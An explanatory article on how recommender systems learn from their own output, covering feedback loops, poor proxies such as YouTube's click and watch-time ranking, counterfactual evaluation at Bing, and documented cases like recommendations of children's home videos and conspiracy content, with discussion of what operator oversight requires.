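# Unintended behavior in deployed recommender systems and what it shows about oversight

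## How recommenders learn from their own output, and what oversight of them means

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as posts, videos, songs, accounts to follow and advertisements, to show each user and in what order. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query and works from a record of what this user and millions of others have done before. Amazon deployed the first widely known recommender at large scale in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Social media companies adopted recommenders mostly in the 2010s. TikTok's main feed, where users spend almost all their time, now consists almost entirely of recommendations, and YouTube, Instagram and Facebook tend in the same direction.

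Recommenders train on people's reactions to the systems' own earlier recommendations, so a mistake in what a system shows can cause it to learn something wrong. Since 2012, several have behaved in ways their operators did not intend, did not notice for months or years, or could not explain. Knowing how a recommender normally works helps explain what went wrong in these cases.

### From a pool of items to a feed

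Most large platforms share a basic design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues, including co-authors who worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). The system starts with everything on the platform that moderation has not removed. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter picks a few hundred to a few thousand candidates from what may be billions of items. A current example is X, formerly Twitter, which released the code behind its For You feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In its notes to the code, X lists two main sources of posts: the accounts a user follows, and a search through posts from everyone else.

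A slower, more thorough model then predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing, or watching to the end. Such recorded actions are called engagement. The model relies mainly on past behavior, in effect estimating how people with similar histories reacted to similar items.

Next the system has to turn several predictions into one number. Each kind of reaction carries a weight, which people at the company choose, and the score is the weighted sum:

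score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Twitter's earlier code release illustrates how much a ranking depends on the weights. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported the weights based on a documentation file in that release. A like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75. With these weights, a post that a user has a 20% chance of liking and a 0.2% chance of replying to scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154. A post that the same user has a 4% chance of liking and a 2% chance of replying to scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56. The second post ranks higher even though the user is five times less likely to like it, and a reply adds the same amount to the score whether it is furious or grateful.

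For almost every company, replies are a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what its operator wants, which may be contented users or revenue some years from now. Narayanan explains that companies settle for a proxy because nobody has a good way to trace the effect of a single post on a long-term goal, whereas engagement provides feedback on every post within moments. Once people use a measure to make decisions, it becomes a less accurate measure of what it was supposed to track, as when teachers teach to the test. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

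After scoring posts, a recommender applies rules. One may spread the feed across topics and authors so that no single one fills it. Another may downrank a post, lowering its position without removing it. The effect of downranking is hard to predict. In Narayanan's toy simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting the chance that a user would see the post by 10% barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold.

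The platform logs what it showed, to whom, and what that person did, then uses these data to train the next version of the model. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a system has two videos, A and B, and users click on each 10% of the time. The system shows each one 100 times, and by chance A gets 12 clicks and B gets 9. A gap of three or more clicks occurs in over half of such trials. From then on, the system shows only the video with the higher recorded click rate. Over thousands of showings, A's recorded rate falls from 12% toward the true 10%, which is still above B's 9%. More showings would tend to correct B's rate too, but the system no longer shows B, so it collects no new data on B and the recorded rate stays at 9%.

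The system may show B again. A's recorded click rate fluctuates as it falls, and in about half of all runs it drops below 9% at some point, which leads the system to show B again. In the other half, the system never does. The same rule could also stop the system from showing B when B is the better video. Even if B's true click rate were 12%, it would get nine clicks or fewer in its first 100 showings more than one time in five.

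This error is hard for anyone monitoring the system to notice because the system looks accurate. It predicts about 10% for A and observes about 10%. It also makes a prediction for B but has no new observations to compare it with, so an engineer who checks the model against its recent log finds no error. Exploration, which means showing some items at random or against the ranking, would reveal the error.

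A recommender's decision to show an item determines whether that item's outcome ever enters the training data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues call this an ML model feedback loop in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023). They distinguish it from four other loops by which part of the process the decision changes.

In a sampling loop, a system's decisions change who uses it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size, one much more interested in a certain item than the other. Users left if the system did not recommend the item to them, and each new user was more likely to belong to the larger group. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. Pagan and colleagues point out that such a loop may be hard to detect because people who give up on a product stop sending it data. Their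 example is speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers.

An individual loop changes what the user wants, an effect known as preference shift. A feature loop changes only the system's record of the user. For example, the hours a user spends on cooking videos depend partly on how many the system offered. A feature loop can be beneficial. In another of the simulations, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new clicks gradually corrected the error. In an outcome loop, the decision changes the person's reaction before it is recorded. The paper's example is a lender who charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Similarly, the top position in a feed draws attention to whatever item is placed there. Some loops also have an adversarial form, in which people adapt on purpose. A creator who notices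 that the ranking favors a certain kind of video has a reason to make more of that kind.

All of these can occur at once in the same feed, and much of the research on remedies uses tests that cannot detect them. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviews 24 papers that tested a correction for bias over repeated rounds of retraining or on live users. It also cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods on fixed past data without ever updating the model. Such tests stop after the first round, so they cannot show whether a correction keeps working. In simulations the paper cites, a correction worked at first but failed after many rounds.

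### Oversight and control

Oversight is the operator's ability to see what a system does, explain it, and change it toward a stated goal. Engineers who work on the safety of aircraft and power plants define this more exactly. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) takes four conditions for controlling any process from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: a goal, the power to act, a model of the process, and observability. Liu and Dean treat the recommender as the controller and the user as the process under control, though they say they do not mean to endorse mind control. A company's oversight is one level higher, where the company is the controller and the process is the recommender together with everyone who uses it.

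The goal has to include safety constraints as well as an objective. A carmaker can write down that its autopilot must not hit other cars. There is no comparable list of what counts as an accident in a feed, so a company may end up checking its recommender against little more than a watch-time target. Intervening is the easiest part for the company, at least on paper, since it can change a weight, add a rule or withdraw a model. It is harder to predict what such a change will do once users and creators have responded to it. That requires a model of the whole process, and Liu and Dean stress that there is no equivalent of Newton's laws for people.

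Observability means that the company can tell from its measurements which state the system is in. Liu and Dean use YouTube Kids as an example of a system that lacked it. In 2017, a writer found violent and sexual videos on the service, which relied on people to flag bad videos. Small children may not realize that a video is disturbing, or may have no way to react, so they may not flag it or watch less. The data could therefore look normal until an adult saw what the child was watching. The company later turned to creators it had approved in advance.

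*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to reset goals when they fail and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires a range of responses wide enough for the disturbances that arise, which Ashby called requisite variety, and subsystems whose goals serve the larger goal. An entity loses control, wholly or in part, when it can no longer set sensible goals or when its systems are no longer on track to reach them.

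Both accounts draw on Ashby, and they overlap a good deal. Sensing corresponds to observability, and Chin and colleagues also hold that good decisions need a good model of the environment. But their additions fit recommenders well. Requisite variety raises the question of whether a handful of weights can steer billions of items and users at all. The requirement that subsystems be aligned covers poor proxies, where a recommender meets its own target but works against its operator's goal. Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to a goal and to whoever holds it. A company can be in control of its advertising revenue and have lost control of how much fraud its feed carries, while a user whose feed filters what she sees of the world may have lost some control that the company never had.

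None of this requires a machine with plans of its own. Chin and colleagues say that systems far below superintelligence can cause loss of control, and that the potential has existed for a long time. The definition is broad enough to include a broken thermostat, but it stays useful as long as one specifies which goal is at stake and whose it is.

### Where the difficulty lies

Narayanan thinks recommenders are hard to oversee because of how they interact with people, rather than because of their mathematics. He calls social media algorithms "simple to understand", since a few sentences can describe what they are trained to do and what data they use, and the companies discuss the methods openly at conferences. But platforms are complex systems, like road traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down. He thinks the anger in a feed comes from the interaction between its users and its ranking,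 so asking which of the two causes it is the wrong question. Researchers are far from being able to observe and explain these loops fully, partly because they lack good methods and partly because they lack access. He thinks even the companies' engineers have "very little" control over the effects.

"Simple" arguably describes how a recommender is built much better than it describes the trained model, which contains patterns that nobody wrote down or labeled. Narayanan himself describes how a system can reconstruct something like a user's race from viewing history, though nobody designed it to. There may be no short explanation of why one post outranked another for one person on one evening. Outsiders can explain even less, since Twitter's earlier release left out key parameters and the trained model's weights, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted. But Narayanan's main point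 still holds, because a company could have a complete explanation of every ranking and still not know what a year of those rankings does to its users.

His account of measurement supports this. The standard tool is the A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. It will show within days whether they open the app less often. An effect that takes six months is much harder to catch, because the company makes many other changes in the meantime and can seldom keep a test running that long. A longer test can change the conclusion, as when Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A/B tests can't detect effects on a whole society. If a feed damages a country's elections, it does so for the people in both groups, so comparing them shows no difference.

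### Four causes

Unintended behavior can come from a software fault, a poor proxy, a feedback loop, or a known problem that the company leaves in place. Each requires a different kind of monitoring.

A software fault is the simplest cause of unintended behavior. The code does something its developers didn't intend, often starting on a particular date, and the behavior stops when they fix the fault. Stray and colleagues describe product teams that continually monitor their metrics for such faults.

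When a proxy is poor, the code works as its developers intended, but they chose the wrong thing to measure. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for every parcel scanned at the right address. A dishonest driver scans the parcel and keeps it. The company's figures look excellent, and examining them more closely will not reveal the theft. The company has to measure something else, such as whether customers have their parcels.

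A feedback loop can do damage even when the code and the proxy are both sound. In the example of the two videos, the system would still be wrong about B even if clicks were exactly what the operator wanted, because its earlier choices left it with too little data. To correct the error, the operator has to gather evidence that normal operation does not produce.

Some problems persist even though people inside the company have found them and perhaps know how to reduce them. Narayanan gives a partial example from early 2021, when Facebook used user surveys to help train models to recognize posts that were "bad for the world". The first version successfully suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version.

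Of the four categories, only the known problem left in place is not caused by a lack of knowledge. Better measurement would have caught the other three sooner, but in this one the company had already detected the problem and someone weighed it against something else. By Chin and colleagues' definition, such a company may not have lost control at all, because it may be reliably achieving the goal it ranks highest, which differs from the goal it states in public. A case can also change category. A poor proxy becomes a known problem on the day an employee explains it to someone with the power to change it, so the history of a case needs to include internal dates as well as public ones.

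### What a record of cases can show

The same facts are useful for comparing every case: when the behavior began, who first noticed it, when and how they did, whether anyone found a cause, what changed, and what the company said in reply. The detection lag is the time between when the behavior began and when someone able to report it first noticed it.

These facts exist only for behavior that somebody detected and made public, so they leave out failures that no one noticed and failures that a company fixed without disclosing. Companies publish little about how their recommenders behave. In 2023 Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platforms had examined the effects of their own algorithms. Much of the evidence therefore comes from leaks, lawsuits and outside tests, which are biased toward large American platforms and harms that a journalist or an auditor can see from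 outside.

The record of documented cases cannot give a rate of failure, because it omits undetected failures and does not count the systems that ran for years without trouble. The known lags between the start of a behavior and its discovery probably also understate how long such behavior goes unnoticed, since a behavior that began in 2024 and takes five years to surface cannot appear in a record that stops in December 2026. Documented cases can establish that a given kind of failure happens, by what mechanism, and what it took for someone to notice it.

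## Click ranking and the first engineering warnings, 2012 to 2016

One of the earliest well-documented cases arose because YouTube used a poor proxy. Until March 2012, the site chose which videos to suggest by how many clicks they received. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube compared this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel.

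Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, described the effect in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). His team had applied machine learning to the recommendations to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. But someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and have to keep trying other videos. A viewer who needed five attempts produced five times as many clicks as one who found the footage at once, so bad recommendations could raise the company's main measure of success.

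### The reply girls

Some creators learned to exploit this. From about mid-2011, young women whom other users called "reply girls" posted videos labeled as responses to popular videos. According to Eördögh's Daily Dot article *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls* (2012), the thumbnails showed cleavage, the videos had little to do with the ones they answered, and misleading tags got them into the list of related videos. Most viewers left within seconds, but they had already clicked. Sources told Eördögh that reply girls earned between a few thousand dollars and $10,000 a month.

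Goodrow's team found the problem by studying what users did after they clicked, a lesson he dates to 2011, while viewers and other creators noticed it independently in the sidebar. The practice had run for about eight months when their complaints reached the press in February 2012, according to Eördögh, in *YouTube's traffic still affected by the Reply Girls* (2012). People must have noticed the videos before they organized against them, so detection took at most eight months. Many had clicked "dislike", but YouTube's system treated a dislike much like a comment, as Gawker pointed out at the time, so it helped the video rise. YouTube had also built classifiers in 2011 to keep racy videos out of its recommendations, but they didn't stop the reply girls.

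### What watch time corrected and what it missed

YouTube labeled the reply girls as spam, and in mid-March 2012 it made watch time the leading signal for its suggestions. Daily views fell by about 20%. Alejandra Gaitan, the best-known reply girl, told Eördögh that her videos now lasted one to five hours in the related list, down from one or two days. Her views dropped from hundreds of thousands to barely a thousand. The change also affected creators who had nothing to do with reply videos. One blamed it for the loss of at least 15% of his traffic, while another gained 15% for unclear reasons.

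Eördögh described the new ranking as YouTube's answer to the reply girls. The announcement did not name them, and Goodrow describes a longer process of data collection and meetings, so the outcry may have affected the timing more than the decision. Later in 2012 YouTube said its suggestions had previously rewarded videos for attracting clicks, adding "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" It then extended the watch-time ranking to search.

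Ranking by watch time fixed the specific error, because a viewer who left after five seconds now counted for only five seconds. It is less clear whether people watched more in total. YouTube reported an immediate rise, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) reported that views and total time had both fallen since January, while the average time per video had grown from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. This 17% increase would not quite make up for a 20% drop in views, although the two figures may cover different periods.

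Watch time was also an imperfect proxy. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and watch time counted those hours as a success. YouTube later asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued", and trained a model to predict ratings for viewers who did not respond. Even a perfect survey of satisfaction would not measure accuracy, since, as Goodrow noted, a person can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

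In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and demoted them. Over two and a half months, watch time rose by 0.5% compared with applying no limits. The ranking had apparently been reducing the watch time it was supposed to maximize.

### How a system confounds its own data

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), by engineers at Microsoft and their colleagues, described a problem that a better proxy would not have solved. It studied the system that places ads on Bing's search pages. The system predicts how likely a user is to click on each ad, uses the predictions to choose and position the ads, and learns from the resulting clicks.

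They wanted to know whether the prediction for the second ad on a page should take account of the ad above it. To find out from existing data, they drew 2,000 pages on which the system had given the top ad a click probability below 15% and 2,000 on which it had given a higher one. Then they counted clicks on the second ad:

| | All pages | Second ad predicted weak | Second ad predicted strong |
|---|---|---|---|
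| Top ad predicted weak | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| Top ad predicted strong | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, the second ad did better below a strong top ad, but it did worse within each of the other two columns. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened here because strong ads tend to appear together: 500 pages with a strong top ad also had a strong second ad, compared with 176 of the other pages. This is probably because people searching for something to buy click more on every ad, which the system's predictions already reflected. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but even a larger sample would not establish how a strong top ad affects the second ad, because an unrecorded factor could reverse the result again.

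If the pattern within the columns is real, a new model that used it would predict clicks more accurately and would lower its predictions for second ads on commercial searches. Some of those ads would then miss the threshold for the prominent positions above the search results. Bottou and colleagues expected that Bing would probably lose clicks and money as a result, even with the better model. Engineers could adjust the threshold to compensate, but they could not tell from the data where the system would end up.

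Three years later, Google engineers gave a broader warning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which listed the maintenance problems that teams build up when they deploy machine learning quickly. One is the direct feedback loop, in which a model influences its own training data. They considered hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world, a harder problem. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If engineers improve the first, people click differently on the reviews, and the second system learns from those clicks. Its new choice of reviews then changes how people react to the products, although no code connects the two systems. Hidden loops can also form between companies, as when a bug in one investment firm's market model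 changes how a rival's model buys and bids.

These examples are hypothetical, and the paper does not report an incident caused by a feedback loop. It does mention a sudden software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. A loss that large is noticed quickly, but Sculley and colleagues thought feedback loops were harder to detect when they worked gradually, which can happen when a company seldom updates its models.

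Their advice on monitoring included setting alerts for when a system takes some action unusually often and comparing predicted outcomes with observed ones. They called the comparison surprisingly useful but noted that a model can pass it by always predicting the average. A recommender that has wrongly stopped showing a good video can also pass, as in the earlier example of videos A and B.

### Exploration and inverse-probability weighting

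Sculley and colleagues, citing the work at Bing, suggested some randomization as a remedy for direct loops. Random choices help because they don't depend on what the user wants. If the system sometimes picks items at random and records the probability of each pick, engineers can use the log to estimate how a different rule for choosing items would have performed.

For every showing, the system logs the item, the reward (here, 1 for a click and 0 for none) and p, the probability with which it chose that item. Engineers then work out how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same item for the same user. They multiply each reward by the ratio of the two probabilities and average over all n showings:

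estimated value = (1/n) × sum of [reward × (new probability / p)]

This is inverse-probability weighting. Suppose a system shows video A with probability 0.9 and video B with probability 0.1. Of 1,000 showings, A gets 900 with 90 clicks and B gets 100 with 15 clicks. The system got 105 clicks, or 0.105 per showing. A policy that always shows B would never have shown A, so A's clicks get a weight of 0/0.9 = 0, and B's get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate for that policy is (15 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.15 clicks per showing. The same log can be used to evaluate other policies. For one that shows each video half the time, the weights are 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1, and the estimate is 0.125.

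In this example, dividing B's 15 clicks by its 100 showings would have been enough. The weighting becomes necessary when the system treats users differently, as every recommender does. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users are interested in B's subject, and the system shows B to them with probability 0.9 and to the other 500 with probability 0.1. The interested users see it 450 times and click 90 times, and the others see it 50 times and click twice. B's raw click rate is 92/500, or 18.4%. This overestimates the rate for all users because the system showed B mostly to interested ones. The weighted estimate is (90/0.9 + 2/0.1) / 1,000 = 12%, which is correct if the two groups' true click rates are 20% and 4%.

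Bottou and colleagues tested the method on 22 million Bing search pages over five weeks. On each page they multiplied the threshold for the prominent ad positions by a random number, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They used this log to estimate what would have happened with other thresholds. They also lowered the thresholds by about 18% on a second group of pages, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

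### Where the estimate fails

The estimate is noisy when p is small. In the first example, a 95% confidence interval around 0.15 runs from roughly 0.075 to 0.225, so B might still be worse than A, whose click rate is 0.10. If p for B were 0.01, B would be shown about ten times, and each click would add 0.1 to the estimate.

Bottou and colleagues dealt with this by discarding showings whose weights exceeded a limit, then calculating how much the discarded part could change the estimate. If 5% of what the new policy would show lies in that part, the true click rate can be at most 0.05 above the estimate, apart from ordinary sampling error. If the share is around 40%, more data of the same kind won't help much, and the system has to explore differently.

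When p is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. A recommender that always shows its highest-scoring item gives every other item a p of zero. The log then contains no data about those items, and later analysis cannot supply the missing data.

The method also measures only the reward in the log, over the period the log covers. If video B had belonged to a reply girl, the estimate of 0.15 clicks per showing would have been statistically sound and would have supported showing more of her videos. Bottou and colleagues warned against judging a change by revenue alone, since a company can easily raise revenue at the expense of users and advertisers. They recommended additional measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance.

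Their calculation treats each page as a separate trial, so it leaves out slower changes, such as users gradually learning to ignore ads or advertisers changing their bids the next month. They proposed a way to estimate how advertisers would respond to very small changes, but considered it practically impossible to model several weeks of auctions at once. A company can measure some slow effects on users with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without a feature for months, but it has to wait for those effects to appear.

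### Later methods and their use by large platforms

Researchers have since looked for ways to break the loop with less randomness. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) note that past reactions influence future recommendations only through the system's own estimates of what users like. The operator has those estimates on file, so the method, causal adjustment for feedback loops, can use them to change how much each past reaction counts in training. In simulations it predicted users' preferences better than earlier corrections did, but the study did not include a test on a live platform.

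Another approach uses a small random sample. The simplest version, called epsilon-greedy, shows a random item in a small fraction of cases and the best-scoring item otherwise. Sani, Hosseini and Rabiee (2023) point out in *Epsilon non-Greedy* that such samples stay small because random items annoy users and reduce revenue. They train a small model on the random sample alone, then train a larger one on all the data while pushing it to match the small model's predictions for items that users have never seen. Their system also favors items with uncertain scores to improve the next round of data. They tested this on two existing datasets.

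Large platforms have been slow to adopt exploration, partly because their usual tests make it look bad. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper, reports that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no effect or a loss of engagement. The experiments ran on one of the largest short-video platforms, with billions of users. The baseline was a production system that had no explicit exploration strategy, a decade after the work at Bing.

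One flaw in the usual test is interference, which occurs when one group in an experiment affects another. If users in the test group help the system discover a good new video, it recommends that video to the comparison group too, so the difference between the groups doesn't reflect the benefit. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. When the system reserved slots for new and little-seen videos, 119% more of them collected over 100 positive reactions within a week, after the extra exposure had ended.

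To test whether discovering new videos matters to viewers, researchers hid random parts of the catalog from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The evidence is indirect, since hiding old videos is not the opposite of discovering new ones, and the satisfaction figures were a model's predictions. But it suggests that short tests had undervalued exploration.

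In 2026, companies described several deployments or live tests, most of them cautious. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that boosting little-explored content often backfires in production. The paper describes a system that Alibaba's shopping service Taobao had run for more than six months for tens of millions of daily users. The system recycles items that the ranking model scored highly but that users were never shown. Users discovered 3.5% more categories and finished more videos. This is useful, but it does not help items that the model wrongly scores low, which is the error that feedback loops tend to preserve.

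*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that the short-video app Kwai tested reserved quotas in Brazil, including one for new items. Usage time rose by 0.37%, but the test lasted seven days and also introduced quotas for watch time and sharing, so it is weak evidence about the effect of exploration alone. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a system that suggests opening questions for conversations and also learns from questions people type unprompted, which do not depend on what the system chose to show. The variety of questions it displayed grew by 31%.

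A platform can also explore by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes an experiment run in the spring of 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking score of these videos for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one. In that group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The reversal was directly visible because the platform wanted to reduce time on the app and the experiment measured it.

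The increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The reminders produced the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. The randomization makes the increase credible, but the explanation is less certain, because the effect is very large for at most one boosted video per person and only 18% of the treated users received a reminder.

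## Patterns that outsiders found on YouTube, Spotify and Facebook's ad system, 2016 to 2020

The Chinese platform that sent bedtime reminders discovered its error because it had a comparison group. Outsiders have no comparison group and no access to the logs, but in four cases between 2016 and 2020 they drew attention to a pattern before the company acknowledged it. Some used a script to follow recommendations, one noticed a song's odd play count, and others bought ads and checked who received them.

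### Home videos of children

Jonas Kaiser of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Yasodara Córdova wanted to map Brazilian YouTube and its political channels. *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019) describes how they started with 451 channels, added the ones those channels' owners promoted, and followed YouTube's channel suggestions for five rounds. The resulting network had 12,341 channels, including about 50 sexually suggestive ones. The team found that some recommendations attached to the most-viewed videos on those channels led to videos of small children, lightly dressed, swimming or doing the splits.

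The researchers call the discovery pure luck, because they had looked closely at only about 3,000 of the channels. Following recommendations from more than half of the channels eventually led to the children's videos, but it usually took more than ten clicks.

The New York Times published the findings on June 3, 2019, in an article the NZ Herald also carried. One video showed a ten-year-old girl from near Rio de Janeiro playing in a backyard pool with a friend. It drew 400,000 views, which frightened her mother. The team had also programmed a server to open videos and follow YouTube's top suggestions thousands of times. When the server started from sexual videos, the suggestions often moved to videos of younger and younger women, and then of girls of five or six in bathing suits.

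This can happen without any rule about children. Recommenders commonly treat two videos as similar if the same people watch both. One standard measure is the number of shared viewers divided by the square root of the product of the two audience sizes. Suppose 20 accounts have watched a family's pool video and 25 have watched another family's gymnastics video. Ten accounts, all looking for lightly dressed children, have watched both. The similarity is 10/√(20 × 25) = 0.45. A popular video about family vacations has 400 viewers, two of whom also watched the pool video, so the similarity between those two is 2/√(20 × 400) = 0.02. The system links the pool video to the gymnastics video 20 times as strongly as to the vacation video. It then suggests the pool video to the next person who watches the gymnastics video, and everyone who accepts the suggestion strengthens the link.

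Home videos are especially vulnerable because they are meant for few viewers. Most of the children's videos that Kaiser and Rauchfleisch inspected on one type of channel had three or four views, while one that showed a barely dressed child had over 250,000. If the only other viewers are a few relatives, a few dozen strangers can determine what the system links the video to. This mechanism is an inference, since YouTube has not published an explanation. The Times article gave a similar explanation, that the system had learned partly from users who sought out revealing images of children.

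These recommendations were a success by the usual measures. Viewers kept watching, and Kaiser called the suggestions "disturbingly on point." But the children in the videos were the people at risk, and logs of viewers' reactions would not record any harm to them.

It is not publicly known when the grouping began. In February 2019 the YouTuber Matt Watson posted a video in which a new account got from swimwear videos to videos of young girls within a few clicks. The sidebar then offered little else. Press coverage focused on predators' comments, and YouTube disabled comments on many videos of children. YouTube left the recommendations running, and they promoted the pool video months later.

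When the Times alerted YouTube, the company removed several videos but left many others up. The system also immediately stopped linking some of the videos to one another, which YouTube said was probably due to routine adjustments. According to Mediaite's *NY Times Report Finds Youtube's Algorithm May Have Driven Users to Videos*, the reporter Max Fisher said that the company first insisted the timing was a coincidence, then conceded that the change might be related to the alert. Around the same time, YouTube withdrew the channel suggestions that the researchers had used, so nobody could repeat the study. YouTube said people seldom clicked on the suggestions.

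YouTube announced in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* that it had begun limiting recommendations of videos showing minors in risky situations, and had applied the limits to tens of millions of videos. It also barred younger children from livestreaming without an adult. But it declined to stop recommending videos of children altogether, which the researchers considered the one change that would prevent a recurrence. YouTube could already identify such videos automatically, but said it kept recommending them because creators rely on recommendations, which account for 70% of views, according to Tubefilter (2019).

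Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban such recommendations and accused YouTube of protecting its advertising revenue, his office reported in *Senator Hawley Calls Out YouTube for Refusing to Stop Recommending Videos* (2019). Whatever its motive, from June 2019 YouTube knew about any remaining risk and had weighed it against traffic.

### Conspiracy videos and "borderline content"

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations at Google until 2013, says he noticed the system promoting more flat-Earth videos than videos saying the Earth is round. He recounts in EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* that he could not persuade his colleagues even to recognize the problem. If he is right, someone inside the company knew about it roughly six years before YouTube announced a remedy. No public record from the company confirms his account.

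After leaving, Chaslot wrote a program that searched for a phrase and recorded the videos YouTube recommended most often from the results. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017) summarizes some of his findings. When he asked whether the Earth was flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos said it was flat. When he asked about climate change, 70% of the recommended videos called it a hoax, compared with 25% of the first 20 Google results for a similar question. Chaslot called this an unintended consequence, but *Youtube and alternative facts* argues that YouTube must have known about it by then and was therefore responsible.

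The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what videos were available. People who accept that the Earth is round have little reason to make videos about it, so an unbiased system might still recommend mostly flat-Earth videos. A similar problem affects the study of the 2017 French presidential election by Chaslot's group, AlgoTransparency. The group's script searched daily for each of the 11 candidates and followed the top three recommendations through six rounds (MediaShift, 2017). Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Marine Le Pen and François Asselineau made up nearly 60% of the candidates named in the titles of the most recommended videos, although Asselineau was polling below 1%. But a name in a title does not show whether the video supports the candidate, and the group did not report how many videos existed about each candidate.

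In Rosenblatt (2019), *YouTube announces it will no longer recommend conspiracy videos*, Chaslot explains that the system, which optimized for watch time, learned from extremely active viewers and steered others toward the same habits. A person who watches ten hours a day contributes as much watch time as 20 people who each watch half an hour. If such viewers disproportionately like conspiracy videos, those videos will score higher than they would if each person counted once.

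Google rejected both the method and the results. It told The Next Web that it could not reproduce the results and that its recommendations also relied on surveys, likes and shares (*'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm*, 2019). YouTube's product chief denied that extreme videos were more engaging. Watch time rose after YouTube demoted tabloid videos in 2015, which gives that denial some support.

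On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would begin recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline" content, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, a flat Earth and false claims about the September 11 attacks. The change applied to less than 1% of videos, initially only in the United States. People could still find the videos by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to subscribers.

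To identify such videos, YouTube collected up to nine opinions on each video in a sample, consulted doctors about medical claims, and trained models to apply these judgments to other videos. In effect, it added a separate measure of video quality to the ranking.

Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported in June that views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average fall of 70% in US watch time of these videos from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel, comparing four weeks in September and October with January. The two figures do not form a trend because they measure different things, views and watch time. Both also depend on YouTube's unpublished list of borderline videos.

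Chaslot then helped to check the claim from outside YouTube. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) used a script to visit more than 1,000 news and information channels every day from October 2018 to February 2020. The script opened each channel's latest video and recorded the first 20 recommendations. They then used a classifier to identify conspiratorial videos among those recommended most often, based on their titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments. In a test against human judgments, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

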